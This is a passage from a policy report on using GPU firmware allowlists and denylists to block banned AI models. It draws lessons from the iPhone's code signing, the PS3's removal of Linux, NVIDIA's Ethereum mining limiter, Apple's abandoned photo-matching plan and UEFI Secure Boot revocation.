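The reply is fairly convincing for the iPhone. Buyers can know about the restriction beforehand and choose another brand of phone. It is hard to say how many of them want the restriction, though, because the iPhone has no setting to turn it off, whereas many PCs let owners install their own signing keys. In May 2026 Apple said it had blocked 2.9 million attempts in a month to install or open apps from unapproved sources. Some of the people making those attempts had surely been tricked, and others knew what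 they were installing, but Apple's figure doesn't separate them.

The reply fails for the PS3. Sony imposed the limit after the sale, so buyers had not accepted it, and the security at stake was mainly that of Sony's platform. The case also supports the technical half of Doctorow's argument, because Sony was worried about one use of Linux but removed Linux altogether, including its use for radar images and home-made games.

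Doctorow's technical point is stronger against denylists than against allowlists. Altered copies can get past a denylist, as with GLM-5.3. An allowlist avoids this by giving up general-purpose computing. The iPhone can block programs Apple dislikes because it blocks every program Apple has not approved.

Security is also a weaker argument for a model list on an AI chip than for the iPhone's list. Apple can tell owners that its list protects them, whereas a model list would mostly protect other people. Protecting others could still justify the list, as it justifies many laws, but the list would then need the kind of public decision that a law gets, and a manufacturer's terms of sale would be a poor substitute for that.

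### Programs and weights

The iPhone's success with signed programs applies only partly to AI models. Apple makes every iPhone, so its list covers all of them from the day of sale, whereas a model list would miss the AI chips already in use. Apple also has leverage over developers that an AI authority would lack, because developers need its signature to reach iPhone owners, and most want customers enough to identify themselves and follow the rules. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can upload the result without an app store, and may not want customers at all.

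The more basic difference is that an app is a program and a model's weights are data. Apple's signing rule applies to executable code, and its European rules forbid apps from downloading more code. Neither requires a signature on the photographs, songs or documents that an app opens. A signed music player can play songs that Apple has never examined, and a signed app that opens model files could likewise load weights that Apple has never examined. The app's signature would remain valid because its code had not changed.

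An authority could therefore copy Apple's whole system and approve every program on a GPU without controlling which models run. Each approved program would also have to check the weights, as with the certificates for Llama 70B. That rules out today's standard AI software, which loads whatever file the user gives it. Sony had the same problem with Other OS. Once the console let Linux start, Linux ran whatever the user chose.

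## Nvidia's mining limiter: a graphics card that refused one kind of work

Apple and Sony checked who had signed a program before letting a device run it. In 2021 NVIDIA sold graphics cards that ran programs from anyone but slowed to about half speed if the work looked like mining for Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency. The limiter was a denylist with one entry, which described a behaviour instead of naming a file. It lasted less than two years and is the closest precedent for a model list on a GPU.

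### Why NVIDIA slowed its own cards

Until September 2022, computers earned Ethereum by competing to add the next entry to its public ledger. Each computer repeated a hash calculation with different inputs until one computer found a result the network accepted. A good graphics card did the calculation tens of millions of times a second, a speed miners measure in megahashes per second (MH/s). *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) explains that miners commonly joined pools that divided the rewards by speed. In such a pool, a card that ran at half speed earned half as much.

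Miners and gamers wanted the same cards during a chip shortage. The RTX 3080 had a suggested price of $699 but sold for up to $2,400, according to The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage*. On 18 February 2021, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Miners could instead buy a separate line of NVIDIA cards without display outputs.

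NVIDIA said it wanted its gaming cards to reach gamers. Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that it also had a financial motive. The mining cards fetched higher prices, and gaming cards that miners never bought could not flood the second-hand market when mining collapsed.

### How the card recognised mining

NVIDIA published few technical details. Wuebbling wrote only that the driver detected specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm. Smith explains that detection was feasible because Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of reading from random places in memory, and memory speed limits how fast it runs. Games and most other programs use a card very differently.

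It made sense for the limiter to check a program's behaviour. Anyone can rewrite a mining program, so a list of banned files would have been useless within days. But every Ethereum miner had to do the same calculation, because the network rejected any other result, so even a rewritten program could be recognised by the work it did.

NVIDIA also had to stop owners from installing a driver without the limiter. The company described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the card's firmware and the silicon, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. In practice, the card relied on signature checks of both the driver and the firmware. NVIDIA first told the magazine that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, then said only that end users could not remove it from the driver.

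### How long the limit held

Reviewers tested different cards with different settings, so the speeds in this table can be compared only within a row or between the RTX 3060 rows.

| Date | What happened | Mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 went on sale with the limiter | 22 MH/s |
| March 2021 | NVIDIA released a driver without the full limiter by mistake | Over 50 MH/s on an RTX 3060 |
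| May 2021 | NVIDIA began selling cards with a revised limiter | 21 MH/s on a new RTX 3060 |
| 15 August 2021 | Mining software recovered part of the lost speed | Up to about 41 MH/s on an RTX 3060 Ti, compared with about 60 without a limiter |
| 7 May 2022 | Mining software recovered all of it on most cards | 108–110 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti, up from 77 |
| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum stopped using mining | None |
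| October 2022 | NVIDIA dropped the limiter | 103 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti, up from 75, mining a similar currency |

The launch-day figure comes from Sandhu's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Gaming OC 12GB* (2021). Less than three weeks later, the limiter had largely failed because of NVIDIA's own mistake. The company had given developers and Windows testers an early driver that, it said, "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* confirmed that the card's mining speed more than doubled with that driver.

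The signature checks did not block the driver, because NVIDIA had signed it. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and had no expiry date. Smith, in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, expected miners to be able to use it indefinitely. The damage was somewhat limited because a few of the driver's other checks still worked and the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

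In May, NVIDIA responded with new firmware that did not work with any driver older than a set version. It shipped this firmware on new RTX 3060s and on newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, models it had previously sold without a limiter. Cards already sold kept their old firmware. The revised limiter also seems to have taken effect sooner. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021), the original RTX 3060 began at 40 MH/s and then slowed down, while the new one ran at the limited speed from the start.

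Miners could not get around this version at all for about three months. In August a popular mining program, NBMiner, raised the mining speed of limited cards from 50% of their full speed to as much as 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* estimated the effect on the RTX 3060 Ti.

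Recovering the remaining 30% took almost nine more months. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the full recovery to 7 May, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed it on an RTX 3080 Ti. That test probably began from the partial recovery, because the card's earlier speed of 77 MH/s was already about 70% of its full speed. Two newer cards had a third version of the limiter, but NiceHash had recovered 90% of their speed by 19 May, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

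Ethereum stopped using mining 131 days after the full recovery. A month later, NVIDIA removed the limiter in a driver update without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) measured the change using Ethereum Classic, an older branch of the currency that people could still mine.

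### Who else the limiter slowed

The limiter seems to have affected almost no one except miners. The best evidence is a test that Puget Systems, a workstation maker, published in October 2021. It compared two RTX 3070 cards from the same manufacturer, identical except for the limiter, in programs for video editing, rendering and building 3D models from photographs. The limited card was no slower in any of them and, if anything, slightly faster. The test covered only one pair of cards and did not include machine learning, but Smith had not seen the limiter trigger in other uses either.

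NVIDIA had announced a limit on Ethereum only, but the revised limiter also slowed Ethereum Classic and a currency called Ergo, while leaving Conflux alone, according to Guru3D's *RTX 3080 Ti mining limiter also affects other cryptocurrencies*. A hobbyist table, the *GPU LHR (Low hashrate / light hashrate) list*, covers 12 currencies and shows Ethereum and four others slowed, with Vertcoin falling to 40% of its normal speed. Whether slowing those four was a mistake depends on what NVIDIA intended, and it may well have been glad to deter their miners too.

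Because the rule was narrow, miners could switch to other currencies. Before the RTX 3060 went on sale, a YouTube reviewer found that it could earn about $6.50 a day mining them at full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*. The narrow rule was also largely how NVIDIA avoided false alarms. The article suggests that a broader detector would have struggled to tell mining from machine learning or cryptography.

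At least one program that promised to remove the limit turned out to be malware.

### Whether gamers got more cards

Little evidence suggests that the limiter made cards cheaper, though nobody seems to have measured its effect directly. Wilson studied resale prices between June and September 2021, when four NVIDIA cards without the limiter sold for 154% to 257% of their launch prices. For the two that offered miners the best value, a 1% rise in Ethereum's price went with a rise of about 0.2% in the card's price the same day. This supports the idea that miners were driving demand, but changes in Ethereum's price explained less than 8% of the daily changes in card prices, even for the RTX 3080. To isolate the limiter's effect, a study would have to compare the prices of limited and unlimited versions of the same card.

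Cards with the limiter made up over 80% of NVIDIA's shipments of current gaming cards in the quarter that ended on 1 August 2021, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. But miners moved to NVIDIA's special mining cards more slowly than the company had hoped. Its *Earnings Call Transcript* puts sales of those cards at $266 million, compared with an expected $400 million, and says that mining's contribution to gaming revenue was hard to quantify.

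Some miners kept buying limited cards. Butt, in *NVIDIA’s GPU Hash Rate Limiter Deemed Pointless By Cryptocurrency Miners*, quotes one with about 30 limited RTX 3060s who said the limiter had not deterred him at all. He had recovered 70% to 74% of their speed. A few miners' accounts don't show what the rest did, but this one is believable given how much the cards could earn. Smith put the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at around $5 a day, which would pay back its $329 list price in 66 days. At half that profit, payback would take 132 days, or somewhat longer if electricity costs did not also halve.

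Card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, months before the limiter failed in May and miners recovered their full speed. By then, some cards were selling at or below list price. The value of cryptocurrencies was falling too, which probably affected card prices far more than NVIDIA's firmware did.

### One calculation and many models

Mining was about the easiest kind of work for a behavioural denylist to block, because it was a single fixed calculation that looked unlike almost everything else and that miners could not change. AI models would be harder to block this way because they have none of these three properties.

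Most language models spend their time multiplying large tables of numbers. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its less dangerous predecessor, GLM-5.2, so a GPU running either should do the same sequence of multiplications on tables of the same size. The numbers in the tables differ, and the choice of experts for each piece of text differs somewhat, but that choice also changes from one question to the next. A detector that looked only at the pattern of work would have almost no way to tell the two models apart.

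Such a detector would handle altered copies of a banned model better than a list of hashes, since further training usually leaves the pattern of work unchanged. But it would also flag permitted models with the same design, even ones that share no weights with the banned model. Checking the weights could distinguish these models, though that is difficult for firmware.

A behavioural check might be able to enforce a broader rule, such as a limit on the size of model a card may run, because a large model reads more data from memory for each word it generates. It might also distinguish training from inference in ordinary cases. Both rules would restrict kinds of work, as NVIDIA's limiter did, but a rule against particular models needs a different kind of check. The user of a model also has more freedom to disguise the work than a miner did, because a slightly different calculation can still produce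 an acceptable answer.

### What a miner earns and what a model's user gains

Mining rates were public, so owners could work out how much income the limiter cost them. Wilson estimates that a card earned $5.55 to $14.55 per day in September 2021, before electricity. The gain from unlocking a card was modest, fairly predictable and available to any owner. NiceHash could serve all these owners with one program, so unlocking each additional card cost almost nothing.

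The gain from running a banned model would vary enormously between users, and it has no standard daily dollar value as mining does. Somebody who wants help with homework would gain perhaps a few cents a day, since a permitted model may be nearly as good. A company that has built its customer service on the banned model would save months of work by continuing to use it. If a banned model helped a criminal steal $100,000, the theft would bring in as much as about 23 years of mining on an RTX 3080, at Wilson's estimate of $11.75 a day.

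NVIDIA only needed to make mining less attractive than other uses of the money, and halving the speed was a reasonable attempt at that. But a thief could make up for half speed by using twice as many chips. If a banned model needs eight H100s, eight more would cost $576 a day at $3 an hour each, which is very little compared with $100,000. A chip would therefore have to block a banned model completely, which would make false alarms more serious. A wrongly slowed card would delay a video editor's work, but a hospital could not use a wrongly blocked model at all.

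Fewer people would probably want to bypass a model list than wanted to mine. Mining was legal in most places, so software companies could advertise their success against the limiter. A government could make it a crime to sell similar tools for banned models, which might slow the tools' spread. But the limiter had to last only until Ethereum mining ended, about 19 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, and it failed before then. Demand for a capable banned model has no such end date, although it should fall once permitted models surpass it.

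### When the maker makes the mistake

The March driver is the part of this history that applies most directly to AI chips. Petrie warned that attackers could exploit one flawed signed release indefinitely, which is roughly what happened with the first RTX 3060s. A company that builds a restriction also needs unrestricted versions of its software for testing, and one of those can reach the public with a valid signature without a stolen key or a clever attacker.

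Some precautions take little effort. NVIDIA could have given its test drivers an expiry date, or signed them with a separate key that only its own development cards accepted. In May it introduced a third precaution, a minimum driver version. A model list could include all three from the first chip sold, but none of them would prevent a mistake in an ordinary public release.

NVIDIA also ended the restriction on its own, without an announcement, once it no longer had a commercial reason to keep it. That was harmless for mining, but a government that relied on a manufacturer's driver to enforce a model list would need its own way to check that each new release still contained the list.

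## Apple's photo-matching plan: a hidden denylist on personal devices

In August 2021, Apple announced a denylist for photographs. iPhones in the United States would compare their owners' pictures with a registry of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Apple would report people who stored a collection of it. Apple dropped the plan before launch, so its error rates in real use are unknown. But the company published the design in detail, and the dispute about it raised several problems that a registry of banned models would share.

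### How a phone would have checked a photo

The registry would have come from child-safety organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold such images. Apple (2021) describes a process that comes down to five steps:

1. Each organisation computes a perceptual hash of every image it holds. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash should stay the same when somebody resizes or slightly crops the picture. Apple's version, NeuralHash, is 96 bits long.
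2. Apple keeps only the hashes that organisations under at least two different governments have submitted. It encrypts them and puts them in the iPhone's signed operating system, so the phone holds the registry but cannot read it.
3. When the owner uploads a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage, the phone compares its hash with the registry in a way that hides the result even from the phone. It then uploads the encrypted result with a small copy of the photo.
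4. Apple's servers can decrypt the matching results only once the account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches. They can never decrypt the rest.
5. A second, independent perceptual hash checks the matching pictures, and then an Apple employee looks at the small copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports the owner to NCMEC.

Step 4 relies on secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into a thousand pieces with a threshold of ten, meaning that any ten pieces can rebuild the secret but fewer reveal nothing about it. Each matching photo would have given Apple one more piece of the key for the user's account.

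The check applied only to photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, so anyone could opt out by turning that service off. This limited the intrusion, but a model list with the same opt-out wouldn't restrict anyone who wanted to run a banned model.

### From photos to accounts

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's registry and found three false matches. To be cautious, it then assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured.

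Suppose an account holds *n* innocent photos and each has a chance *p* of a false match. The expected number of false matches is λ = *np*. If the matches are independent and λ is well below the threshold *t*, the chance of reaching the threshold is roughly λ*ᵗ*e^(−λ)/*t*!. With *p* at one in a million, this gives:

| Photos in the account | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 30 |
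|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 × 10⁻³³ |
| 5,700,000 | 5.7 | 99.7% | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Without a threshold, a false match would have flagged one in ten accounts with 100,000 photos. Apple promised that the chance of falsely flagging any account would be below one in a trillion, and a threshold of 30 matches meets that limit even for an account with 5.7 million photos. Apple said it chose 30 by assuming that every library was larger than the largest real one. For 100,000 photos, a threshold of eight would have met the limit.

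The weak point is the assumption that false matches are independent. People often take many pictures of the same scene, and a perceptual hash is supposed to treat near-identical pictures alike, so one scene could produce many false matches. The second hash and the human reviewer would probably have caught these errors.

On 16 August 2021, the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis pointed out in *Revisiting First Impressions* that the false-match rate depends on the size of the registry, which Apple had not disclosed. A photo compared with twice as many entries has about twice as many chances of a false match. Lewis also noted that 100 million photos is a small sample for a service of this size.

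### What the tests found

On 18 August, less than two weeks after the announcement, a pseudonymous programmer published a working copy of NeuralHash, which Apple had already installed on iPhones with an earlier operating system. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (Tsai, 2021) reports that someone else produced two different images with the same hash within hours. Early tests also found missed matches. *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) reports that the hash survived resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation, although Apple had said that slight cropping would leave it unchanged.

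According to 9to5Mac, Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret. It also pointed to the second check on its servers. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have such collisions too. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argues that the discovery was unsurprising and changed little. That seems right for false accusations, because a forged match would still have had to get past the second hash and a human reviewer. Firmware that blocks a model within seconds would have no such reviewer.

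A day later, Roboflow (2021) published a search for accidental matches among 1.43 million unaltered images. It found two pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash, one of them a nail and a ski. The images form about a trillion pairs, so the rate was roughly two per trillion. At that rate, a registry of 15,000 entries would produce the three false matches per 100 million photos that Apple measured, and a registry of a million entries would produce two per million, twice Apple's cautious assumption. The threshold could easily compensate for that higher rate. Roboflow concluded that NeuralHash worked better than expected, though two pairs are too few for a reliable estimate.

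Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later ran NeuralHash on 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces for *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They found 12 pairs of different images with the same hash, about 300 times Roboflow's rate. If innocent photos matched a registry of a million entries that often, an account with 100,000 photos of faces would have nearly 60 false matches on average, enough to pass the threshold. This is close to a worst case, since celebrity portraits resemble one another more than family photos resemble the images in such a registry. The same test found no false matches in a set of pictures without people.

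NeuralHash also missed 64.7% of the near-identical pictures in the celebrity set. At that rate, a person would need about 85 altered copies of known images for Apple to expect 30 matches. The test counted only exact matches between hashes, but Apple's design also allowed close matches. The finished system would therefore probably have missed fewer copies and made more false matches. Apple reproduced all the results and told the two researchers that it was looking into solutions.

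### A registry that nobody can inspect

Much of the criticism concerned what the list might contain later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the plan a back door to more surveillance and censorship around the world. Lewis expected governments to demand entries for "terrorist" content first, and later for material that is legal but harmful or that a particular state censors. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), a paper on similar matching tools, research has shown that somebody could hide a second purpose, such as face recognition, inside this kind of scanning software.

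Owners could not check the registry because it was encrypted, and Apple could not check it because it was not allowed to hold the images. Apple's analysis assumed that a child-safety organisation might submit other pictures, by mistake or under coercion. The analysis, which MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) dates to 13 August, a week after the announcement, set out several protections. Every iPhone worldwide would carry the same registry, and Apple would publish a hash of it, so nobody could secretly give one person or country a different registry. Outside auditors could confirm that every entry came from organisations in two jurisdictions. Reviewers would report only images that showed abuse, and Apple said it would refuse any request to add other images.

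The published hash is a good safeguard against secret changes, but neither it nor an audit would show what the entries depict, so two cooperating governments could still have slipped in an entry. Human review was the stronger protection, because a government would also have had to coerce Apple's staff into reporting the wrong images.

Apple's promise to refuse government demands is harder to rely on. Apple already removes apps when governments demand it, and a law could have forced it to comply. Lewis notes that the rule about two jurisdictions was missing from the original announcement. Apple improved the plan by adding the rule within a week, but it could also have removed the rule later.

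Apple postponed the plan on 3 September 2021 (Fortune, 2021) and abandoned it in December 2022. The company said that it could protect children "without companies combing through personal data" (KSL NewsRadio, *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*).

Apple gave a fuller explanation in a letter of August 2023, which Pitz reprints in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". He asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity or religion, and added that a system designed for one government might have to serve others. In 2021 Apple had presented its audits and published hashes as the answer to that question. The registry never went into use, so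 nobody can say whether a government would have succeeded in extending it, but Apple, which was best placed to judge the safeguards, came to agree with much of the criticism.

People also suffer when such a list does not exist. Two people, using the names Amy and Jessica, sued Apple for failing to limit the spread of abuse images. In July 2026 a federal judge, Noël Wise, dismissed the case, accepting Apple's defence under Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026). She also said that no existing law requires companies to search for such images, and that lawmakers should fix the problem. West Virginia's separate suit against Apple will stay in the state's own courts (Douglas, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, 2026).

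A model registry would face similar pressure to expand. Governments might want to add models that answer politically awkward questions, or models from a rival country. Victims of fraud or harassment would have a more sympathetic case for adding the model used against them. Once every chip can refuse a model, blocking another takes only a new entry, and the argument that blocking is impractical no longer holds.

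### Thirty loads of the same model

The threshold protected iPhone owners because a library contains thousands of different photos, and 30 of them are extremely unlikely to match by accident. An AI chip may load the same model every day for a year. If the list wrongly matches that model once, it will match it every time, so a 30-match threshold would delay the mistake until the 30th load without making it less likely.

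Counting different banned models wouldn't help much either, because few owners run 30 of them and one may be enough to do serious harm. Apple wanted to find people with collections, so it could overlook the first 29 images, but a chip has to refuse a dangerous model the first time someone tries to run it.

The firmware could instead compare many tables of weights within one model and require most of them to match. This would reduce chance matches between unrelated models, but those are already rare when the firmware compares weights. The firmware is more likely to mistakenly block a permitted relative of a banned model, and requiring most tables to match would do little to prevent this because nearly all of the relative's tables would match.

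False matches would also affect people differently under a banned-model list than under Apple's plan. False photo matches would have been scattered across accounts, and most of those accounts would never have reached the threshold. If a banned-model list wrongly matches one harmless model in 10,000, it blocks 100 out of a million, and everyone who uses one of those 100 loses it at once. A mistake that affects thousands of people is easy to notice, though, and the authority can correct it for all of them by making one exception for that model.

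### Publishing the registry

A registry of banned models could be public, unlike Apple's. Apple said hiding the entries protected its registry from malicious use, and publishing the images would have been a crime. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so an authority could publish each banned model's name and hash and the reason for the ban. Anyone could then download the file, check it against the hash, and dispute the reason. This would guard against political entries better than any of Apple's safeguards, because outsiders could judge the list's contents as well as its origin.

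The drawback of a public registry is that it shows people which models they need to alter and gives them a convenient catalogue of the most dangerous ones. With exact hashes, keeping the list secret would do little to prevent this, because owners could learn that a file is listed when the chip refuses it. Apple's system avoided that problem by keeping the match result hidden from the phone, which was possible only because the system reported matches and didn't block anything.

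Secrecy is more useful for similarity matching. If the authority published how close a copy must be to count as a match, people would know how much to change to avoid one. Publishing the names of the banned models but keeping the details of the comparison secret seems a reasonable compromise. Those details might not stay secret for long, though, since outsiders quickly recovered NeuralHash from phones already on sale.

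### How much difference to tolerate

Every similarity list needs a limit on how different two items may be and still match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured the effect of changing that limit in PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash from Microsoft that more than 150 organisations use. At the stricter of two settings, it missed 24.1% of the near-identical celebrity pictures and wrongly matched one pair of different pictures. The looser setting reduced the misses to 17.8%, which added 294 true matches, but raised the number of wrongly matched pairs to 32.

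The trade-off could easily be worse for models than for photos, because many lawful models are close relatives of a banned one, as GLM-5.2 is of GLM-5.3. A looser matching limit would catch more copies that people had trained for longer or merged with other models, but it would also block more of those relatives.

Even a correct match is weaker evidence of harm for a model than for a photo. A cropped copy of an illegal image is still illegal, but a derivative of a banned model may have lost the ability that led to the ban, for instance if somebody cut it down to a small translation tool. A denylist tolerant enough to match altered copies would block that tool along with dangerous copies, and the tool's maker would need a way to have it examined and exempted. Each exemption approves one particular file, so a denylist with more tolerant matching has more need of an allowlist beside it.

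## UEFI Secure Boot: PC firmware that keeps both lists

Most PCs already keep both an allowlist and a denylist for Secure Boot, a firmware check that Windows has supported since Windows 8 in 2012. (UEFI is the standard that this firmware follows.) Secure Boot is meant to block bootkits, malicious programs that start before the operating system and can then control it. Apple's photo registry never went into use, but Secure Boot's lists have been in use for 14 years on machines from many makers, so they are good evidence of how much work it takes to maintain each kind of list.

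### How the two lists work together

The firmware keeps an allowlist, db, of the certificates and hashes it accepts, and a denylist, dbx, of those it refuses. As ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* explains, a boot loader (the program that starts the operating system) runs only if db accepts it and dbx doesn't list it. Glasklar Teknik's *So you want to dabble with custom Secure Boot keys?* gives the example of two operating systems signed with the same key. If the key is in db and the hash of one system is in dbx, the firmware refuses that system and starts the other, although both signatures are valid.

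Changing either list also requires a signature. According to Microsoft (2025), the PC's manufacturer typically owns the top key, which controls a second layer of keys, and anyone with a second-layer key can update db and dbx. Microsoft usually holds one of these second-layer keys. Most PCs also accept Microsoft's certificates for Windows and for other companies' boot software, so in practice Microsoft decides what software may start most PCs, much as Apple decides which apps may run on iPhones.

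Each list makes up for a weakness of the other. One certificate in db can approve thousands of files, which keeps db short, but a file stays approved after someone finds a flaw in it. An entry in dbx cancels that approval. On its own, dbx would do little against bootkits, because an attacker could write a new one that isn't on the list.

Secure Boot only controls how the PC starts. Once Windows or Linux is running, the owner can open any program and load any AI model.

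### BootHole and the 32-kilobyte list

In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB 2, the boot loader that most distributions (versions) of Linux use. An attacker who already controlled a PC could use the flaw to run unapproved code during start-up, even with Secure Boot on. Distributions could fix their copies of GRUB, but the old copies still had valid signatures. Each distribution also builds its own copy, so every copy has a different hash. The programmer mjg59, who worked on Secure Boot support for Linux in 2012, later wrote that everyone involved in specifying the system had been "a touch naive" about this.

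Debian's *SBAT.md* reports that blocking the vulnerable copies took three certificates and 150 hashes, which used about 10 kB of the 32 kB that a PC typically has for dbx. Each hash takes 32 bytes and its owner's label another 16, so the hashes came to about 7.2 kB, and the certificates probably made up most of the rest. Together with earlier entries, dbx could reach almost 15 kB, so two more incidents of the same size would have overfilled it. Even an empty dbx has room for fewer than 700 hashes.

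Microsoft could have saved space by revoking its own signing certificates instead of individual files. But each certificate it used for other companies' software had generally signed a whole year's files, so revoking one would also have blocked that year's harmless files, including the start-up software on some graphics cards.

Storage should be a smaller problem for an AI chip than for a PC. A registry of a million banned models would take up 32 megabytes, a thousand times more than a PC's dbx can hold. But the chip could read the signed registry from an ordinary disk and keep only the registry's version number in protected memory, which would prevent an owner from substituting an older registry.

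The number of files per flaw would be a bigger problem for models than it was for GRUB. Anyone can make a new copy of a banned model, as people did with GLM-5.3, but a new copy of GRUB can't start a PC with Secure Boot on until someone whose key the PC accepts has signed it.

### Revoking by version number

After BootHole, the Linux community and Microsoft developed Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which revokes versions instead of files:

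1. Before signing a boot loader, its publisher adds a label with the component's name and a generation number, such as "grub,3".
2. When somebody finds a serious flaw in GRUB, each distribution fixes its copy and labels it "grub,4".
3. An update raises the minimum generation for GRUB on every PC to 4.
4. The next time the PC starts, a small program called shim, which runs before GRUB, compares the label with the minimum and refuses anything lower.

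Nobody can change the label without invalidating the signature. One example policy in *SBAT.md* is four lines long and takes 35 bytes, less than a single hash entry in dbx. Raising a minimum from 3 to 4 takes no extra space. A distribution can also have its own number, such as the 2 in "grub.vendorc,2", so an update can block that distribution's faulty copy without affecting the others.

Approved models could carry similar labels. Suppose the signature on Alibaba's original Qwen contained the label "qwen,1", and Airbnb's customised version had both that label and "qwen.airbnb,1". If the authority discovered a serious problem in Qwen itself, it could block the original and every labelled derivative with one short entry raising the minimum number for Qwen. If only Airbnb's version had the problem, the authority would raise only Airbnb's minimum. Cancelling approvals this way would take far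 fewer entries than listing the hash of every compressed or customised copy.

But it would work only on chips that refuse unlabelled models, so version numbers would help an allowlist but do very little for a denylist. SBAT cannot revoke a component that has no label, and someone who makes a derivative of a banned model would usually have no reason to label it. A chip with only a denylist would run that derivative.

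They also assume that the newest version is the safest. That is generally true of GRUB, because the fixed version does the same job without the flaw. But GLM-5.3 is more dangerous than GLM-5.2, so a minimum version would block the wrong model. The authority could make the number count safety corrections instead of releases, but if the problem is that a model is good at building exploits, there may be no corrected version that its users would consider as good. For products that no longer receive fixes, *SBAT.md* recommends raising the minimum above every released version, which disables the product. An authority could do the same to a family of models, but this would block every approved member, including harmless ones.

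### BlackLotus and the cost of revoking a file that works

BlackLotus is a bootkit that gets past Secure Boot by using a flaw in Windows Boot Manager, Microsoft's boot loader. Microsoft had to revoke the old versions as well as fix the flaw in new ones, because the old versions were still validly signed and an attacker with control of a PC could bring one back. Microsoft's *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023) announced a fix in the update of 9 May 2023, with the protection off by default. The later dates come from Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which the company has kept up to date.

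| Date | State of the revocation |
|---|---|
| 9 May 2023 | Available, but owners had to turn it on by following manual steps |
| 11 July 2023 | Simpler steps, still optional |
| 9 April 2024 | New method for customers to test: revoke the 2011 certificate that had signed the old boot managers |
| 9 July 2024 | Microsoft encouraged customers to begin applying it |
| January 2026 | Earliest start that Microsoft had allowed for compulsory revocation |
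| August 2026 | Still optional, with no date for making it compulsory |

Microsoft has promised at least six months' notice before it makes the revocation compulsory. It had not announced a date by August 2026, so the revocation could not become compulsory before February 2027 unless Microsoft shortened the notice. That would be nearly four years after the fix.

The change of method in April 2024 is revealing. There were too many vulnerable boot managers to list by hash in dbx, as Microsoft explains, so the company gave up trying to list them all. It now asks customers to carry out four steps on each PC:

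1. Add a new certificate, issued in 2023, to db.
2. Install a boot manager signed with the new certificate.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to dbx, which blocks every boot manager it signed.
4. Raise the minimum version number in the firmware, so that future flaws need only a higher number.

In effect, Microsoft replaced the certificate on its allowlist because its denylist could not keep up. A PC that revoked the old certificate before it had a new boot manager could no longer start Windows, so Microsoft built the update to prevent anyone from applying the steps in the wrong order.

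Even when applied in the right order, the revocation can stop working machines from starting. It blocks recovery discs, USB sticks and network servers that still use the old boot manager. Microsoft says a company cannot update the files on a network server until all the PCs that start from it accept the new certificate. Some virtual machines failed to start after the revocation, and Microsoft blocked the change on certain HP and Arm-based PCs because of problems in their firmware. Microsoft says it cannot test every combination of hardware and firmware. The revocation also cannot be undone while Secure Boot stays on, even by erasing the disk. If a PC will not start, Microsoft's recovery procedure begins with turning Secure Boot off.

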